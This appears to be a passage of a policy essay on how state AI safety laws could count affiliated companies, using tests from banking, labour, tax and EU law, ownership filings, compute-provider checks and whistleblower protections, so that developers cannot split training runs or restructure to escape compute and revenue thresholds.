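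The court refused to pool the Owens Corning companies because banks had lent to the group based on guarantees from individual subsidiaries, which showed that the banks had relied on the companies being separate. Large AI developers also borrow from lenders who want to know exactly which company owes them money, and the loan documents would be good evidence against pooling.

The doctrine is of little use to an AI regulator because it applies only once a company is bankrupt, and it determines how creditors share the money. It could help a state collect an unpaid fine from a bankrupt developer, but a state could not use it to make a solvent developer publish a safety framework.

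### The integrated enterprise test

Labour law comes much closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. They cite *Radio Technicians v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), which involved a small Alabama radio station. At the time, the National Labor Relations Board took cases about broadcasters only if their yearly receipts were at least $100,000. The station fell below that figure, but the group it belonged to did not. The Supreme Court accepted the board's practice of counting the group as one employer, which brought the station under federal law.

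The board looked at how far the companies' operations were connected, whether they shared managers and owners, and whether one office controlled labour relations. Whoever claims that several companies are one employer must provide the evidence, but does not have to prove fraud or a motive. Courts have also used the test to decide whether a group has the 15 employees needed for federal discrimination law to apply.

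In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the four factors as too vague for that purpose. It would count affiliated companies together only if the usual conditions for veil piercing were met, if the business had split up to avoid the discrimination laws, or if the parent had directed the discrimination. An employer in Illinois can therefore be exempt from a law that would cover an identical employer elsewhere.

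Halden's three wholly owned subsidiaries would probably count as an integrated enterprise if one research director ran them all. The result would be less certain after Halden sold 60% of Halden Labs, because the companies would then have different owners. The test would also need a new third factor, such as who decides what to train and allocates the chips.

This is the best support for Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, but an AI regulator could not simply borrow the test. The labour board was interpreting a limit on receipts that it had set for itself under a broad statute. A court would have much less reason to combine the spending of separate companies under a trigger that covers any "individual or entity" spending more than $1 billion. The legislature would have to write the test into the statute or let an agency adopt it.

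### Control in banking and other fields

US banking law also defines in advance which companies it covers. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares, or controls the election of most of its directors. No one has to prove that the company uses this control. The Federal Reserve can find that a company with a smaller stake has a controlling influence, but it must first give the company notice and a chance to be heard.

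In 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted presumptions about when an investor with a stake below 25% controls a company. They take account of directors, contracts and business dealings as well as shares. For example, the Federal Reserve presumes control if an investor has at least 15% of the votes and its dealings with the company make up at least 2% of the company's revenue or expenses. This is relevant to AI because several large investors in AI developers also sell them computing power.

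European competition law applies a broader test. It treats a parent and its subsidiary as a single economic unit if the parent has a decisive influence on how the subsidiary behaves in the market, and officials can then fine them together. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's highest court confirmed that officials can presume this influence when the parent owns all or nearly all the shares, unless the parent proves otherwise. If the parent owns a smaller stake, officials need evidence of influence, such as board appointments, vetoes and instructions.

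The table applies five tests to two investors in the same developer. One has 27% of the votes but cannot appoint most of the directors. The other has 14% of the equity and no votes.

| Field | What connects two companies | 27% of the votes | 14% without votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking | 25% of a class of voting shares, control over the choice of most directors, or a controlling influence | Connected | Not connected unless the Federal Reserve finds a controlling influence |
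| US sanctions | 50% ownership, with the shares of all blocked owners added together | Not connected | Not connected |
| US tax (controlled groups) | 80% of the votes or value for a parent, or over 50% identical ownership by up to five people | Not connected | Not connected |
| US merger notification | 50% of the voting shares, or a contractual right to appoint half the directors | Not connected | Not connected |
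| EU competition law | Decisive influence, presumed at or near 100% ownership | Connected only if evidence shows influence | Connected only if evidence shows influence |

The tests differ because mistakes have different consequences. Bank supervisors would rather examine a harmless investor than miss a dangerous one. An exporter or a bank clerk applying the sanctions rule needs to get an answer from the share register, without investigating who influences whom.

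### Outside stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

The two investors in the table resemble real ones. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft would hold roughly 27% of the new company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%. The foundation also received the right to appoint and remove the directors. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seats. Both developers have raised large sums since, so the percentages will have changed.

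If Microsoft's shares carried ordinary votes, banking law would treat it as controlling OpenAI, but the ownership tests for sanctions, tax and merger filings would not. A 50% ownership test would also miss the foundation, which had the most formal power because it chose the whole board, even though it owned only about a quarter of the company.

Under the state AI laws, these differences matter for younger laboratories. If a large technology company held 27% of the votes in a start-up with $200 million in revenue, a banking test would add the shareholder's revenue and put the start-up in the upper tier, while a 50% test would leave that revenue out. The differences do not change OpenAI's or Anthropic's position, because each earns far more than $500 million a year by itself.

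SB 53 and the New York bill define an affiliate in almost the same words as the federal securities rules. Those rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or otherwise. California's Corporations Code uses a very similar definition for most purposes. A court interpreting SB 53 would naturally look to the Code's definition, but would not have to adopt it.

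Under that definition, an investor with 27% of the votes would probably not control the start-up if someone else chose the board. The investor could have control, though, if it also supplied nearly all of the start-up's chips and could cut off the supply. Neither the start-up nor the state could be confident of the answer, and the start-up would have to decide for itself before publishing anything.

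A legislature could make the answer more predictable with a presumption:

> A person is presumed to control a developer if it holds at least 25% of the votes, can appoint at least a third of the directors, or both holds at least 10% of the equity and supplies most of the developer's computing power. The presumption does not apply if the developer shows that the person cannot direct the developer's management or policies.

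The last of the three conditions would cover a cloud company with a large non-voting stake, which most existing tests miss. The presumption would sometimes put a start-up with a passive investor in the upper tier until the start-up produced its evidence. That seems acceptable while the duties are mainly to write and publish documents. California's legislature wants its upper tier to cover "well-resourced" developers, and a start-up with such an investor often is one. If the rules required a licence or let a regulator suspend models, a higher threshold would be fairer.

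### SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if two conditions were met. The affiliates had to have taken steps, when they designed their structure, to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability, and the structure had to frustrate a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages.

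Such a clause mattered because the bill's penalties were large. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. For Merrow's $144 million training run, those caps would have been $14.4 million and $43.2 million. If Merrow Labs had trained the model and owned only a lease and some laptops, the state could have asked the court to make Merrow pay.

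The state would still have had to prove why Merrow chose the structure. If Merrow had set up the subsidiary to attract an investor, the clause might not have applied, even though the state could collect nothing from Merrow Labs. The word "unreasonably" would have given Merrow another argument, since limiting liability is a normal reason to form a company. In one respect, the clause would have been easier to use than ordinary veil piercing, because the state would not have needed to prove mixed accounts or missing records.

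The clause also covered only an affiliate's liability for a breach. It would not have added up affiliates' computing power to decide whether the bill covered a model. The bill relied for that on its definition of "person", which included a group acting in concert. New York's legislators later used the same wording.

California's legislators left both provisions out of SB 53. AGORA's copy of the law has no clause on corporate formalities, and neither does the bill before the New York State Assembly. A developer's lawyers could cite the omission as further evidence that California includes corporate groups when it wants to. This evidence is weak because SB 53 was a new bill with much lighter duties, and legislators may have dropped the wording for reasons unrelated to groups.

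SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers in return for access to a developer's products. New York's bill goes slightly the other way by allowing a large frontier developer to argue that another person or entity was responsible for a harm. This does not excuse the developer from its own duties, but it leaves room for a dispute about which company in a group did what.

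For penalties, a legislature could avoid the question of motive by making any company that controls a large frontier developer liable for fines the developer cannot pay. Honest corporate groups would lose little, since a parent that funds its subsidiary properly would never have to pay. The rule would be harsher for an investor wrongly treated as controlling under the presumption above, so it should apply only after the investor has had a chance to rebut that presumption.

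### Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain numerical thresholds, including at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to divide its services by contractual, commercial, technical or other means to avoid these thresholds.

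Suppose a company runs a messaging service with 60 million users in the EU. It could launch a second app, move half of the users there and report 30 million for each. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act prohibits the split if its purpose is to avoid the threshold. The European Commission can also designate the company despite the split, so the company gains nothing even if it is never fined.

Creating a new subsidiary for each app would not help either, because the Act treats a company as an "undertaking", which includes all the businesses connected by control. Article 13 separately covers changes to the services themselves. An AI law needs both kinds of rule, since a developer can divide a training run between subsidiaries or redesign it within one company.

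The EU AI Act has no general clause like Article 13. Its power to designate individual models does part of the same work, because the Commission can bring in a capable model however the provider has arranged the training. The American state laws have no such power. An equivalent clause for them could look like this:

> If a main purpose of dividing a model's training between persons, stages or places was to avoid this law, the law still applies to the model and its developers. The regulator may notify those persons that they are frontier developers, and their duties begin 30 days after the notice.

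### Broad standards and honest companies

A clause like this would cover arrangements that nobody has thought of yet, but it would also worry companies that have legitimate reasons for their arrangements. For example, two university spin-offs might share a partly trained model because neither can afford to train one alone. If their lawyers had written a memo about the threshold, a regulator could treat it as evidence that the companies meant to avoid the threshold, even though any careful company would want such a memo.

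The notice period removes most of the unfairness, because nobody would owe a penalty for misjudging a vague standard before the regulator had given a view. But it would also let a developer deliberately split a training run, release the model and owe nothing until officials noticed. The legislature could limit this by backdating the duties for any company that hid the arrangement or gave false answers about it.

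Advance rulings would also help. The two spin-offs could describe their plan to the regulator and receive a binding answer within, say, 45 days. With only a few dozen companies near the threshold, the work would be manageable. The regulator should publish summaries of its rulings so that the largest developers don't gradually gain knowledge of the rules that newcomers lack.

As a further safeguard, British tax officials must ask an independent panel for its opinion before they use the general anti-abuse rule, adopted in 2013. The rule applies only to arrangements that cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. An AI law could adopt the panel but not this standard, which is so high that it would protect most clever arrangements as well as honest ones.

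A broad standard should only supplement mechanical rules that add up affiliates' revenue and computing power, and the same is true of an offence of splitting a training run. Merger law has a supplementary standard of this kind in its rule against avoidance devices. That rule has produced only a handful of cases in three decades, which suggests that officials rarely use a broad standard when it requires a difficult investigation. A legislature that relied on the standard alone would probably see little enforcement.

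### What ownership filings reveal

Any rule about affiliates depends on what officials can find out. The New York bill requires a privately held large frontier developer to list every owner that holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the information changes materially. The state publishes the names of the developers that file.

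The list of former owners is especially useful. If Halden sold 60% of Halden Labs to three funds, the previous filing would show Halden owning all of it, and the new one would show Halden with 40% and each fund with 20%. Officials would know about the sale and could ask who was still directing the research.

They would not learn the answer from the filing, because the bill does not require disclosure of voting agreements, vetoes, rights to appoint directors or contracts for computing power, which often decide who is in control. A fund with 20% might also have promised to vote as Halden wished. The state's office can ask for more, because the bill lets it prescribe the statement's form and contents.

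The filing requirement is weaker for listed companies, which have to name only owners of 50% or more. Federal securities rules fill much of that gap by requiring investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report their holdings. Developers that consider themselves below the revenue threshold file nothing, which is a larger gap.

### Computing providers, auditors and staff

Data centre operators can see how much computing power a customer uses, even if the customer never files anything. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. They would also have had to record the customer's means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work.

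The California Legislature set its cluster threshold too high to cover some runs that mattered. The duty applied to connected machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Merrow's 30,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, have a combined capacity of 3 × 10^19. A data centre with only those chips would have had no duty to check Merrow, although Merrow used them to pass 10^26 operations in 100 days. A threshold of 10^19 would have covered that data centre.

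The checks would also have missed a training run split between two related companies. If Halden Labs and Halden Compute each rented enough computing power for 0.9 × 10^26 operations, neither would have reached the threshold for a check. The provider might have noticed that the same bank account paid both bills, but it had no duty to look. Requiring providers to identify a customer's controlling owners and add up the usage of connected customers would solve this, and data centres covered by the new American export rule already have to investigate ownership. Customer checks do not help when a developer owns the data centre.

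SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit, as Illinois will from 2028. An auditor with access to the company's accounts could compare the group's structure with its training records and notice that two affiliates had worked on the same model. But the audit checks whether a covered developer follows the rules, so a company that has arranged to fall outside the law does not have to be audited. A legislature could ask auditors of covered developers to report any frontier training that affiliates or former affiliates had taken over.

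Employees may know about an arrangement long before anyone else. SB 53 protects staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people who plan a restructuring are mostly lawyers, accountants and managers, who may not qualify. SB 1047 would have protected employees more generally, as well as some contractors and advisers, and covered warnings about dangerous models below its threshold.

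SB 53's special whistleblower protection also applies only against a frontier developer. Suppose Halden Compute fires an engineer for reporting that the group split a training run to avoid the law. If a court agreed that the split kept Halden Compute from being a frontier developer, the engineer would lose the protection because of the split they reported. California's general whistleblower law might still help, but it would be simpler to protect anyone who reasonably believes that their employer, or an affiliate, is a frontier developer.

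### Seeing a reorganisation and seeing a training run

Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that outsiders would notice a major reorganisation at a leading developer. New companies appear in public registers, hundreds of employees change their job titles, and investors and journalists watch closely. Interpreting the reorganisation is harder. A register shows that Halden Labs has new shareholders, but the agreement that lets Halden choose its research projects may be private. Officials then need documents, interviews and a legal judgement about control.

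Outsiders can see a large data centre's buildings and power supply, but they cannot tell from these whether the chips are training one model, training 20 or answering customers' questions. Once officials have the usage records, most of the remaining work is arithmetic. They can add up the operations performed by two subsidiaries without deciding whether the parent controls either, provided the law requires them to count both.

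The same records would make both kinds of investigation much easier. Each developer near the threshold could keep a chart of its affiliates and large investors, with their voting and appointment rights. It could also keep a log of every large training run, showing which company ran it, whose chips it used, and which earlier model it started from. New York's office could probably require large frontier developers to submit the chart and the log, using its power under the bill to add reporting requirements. In California, the legislature would have to add this requirement itself.
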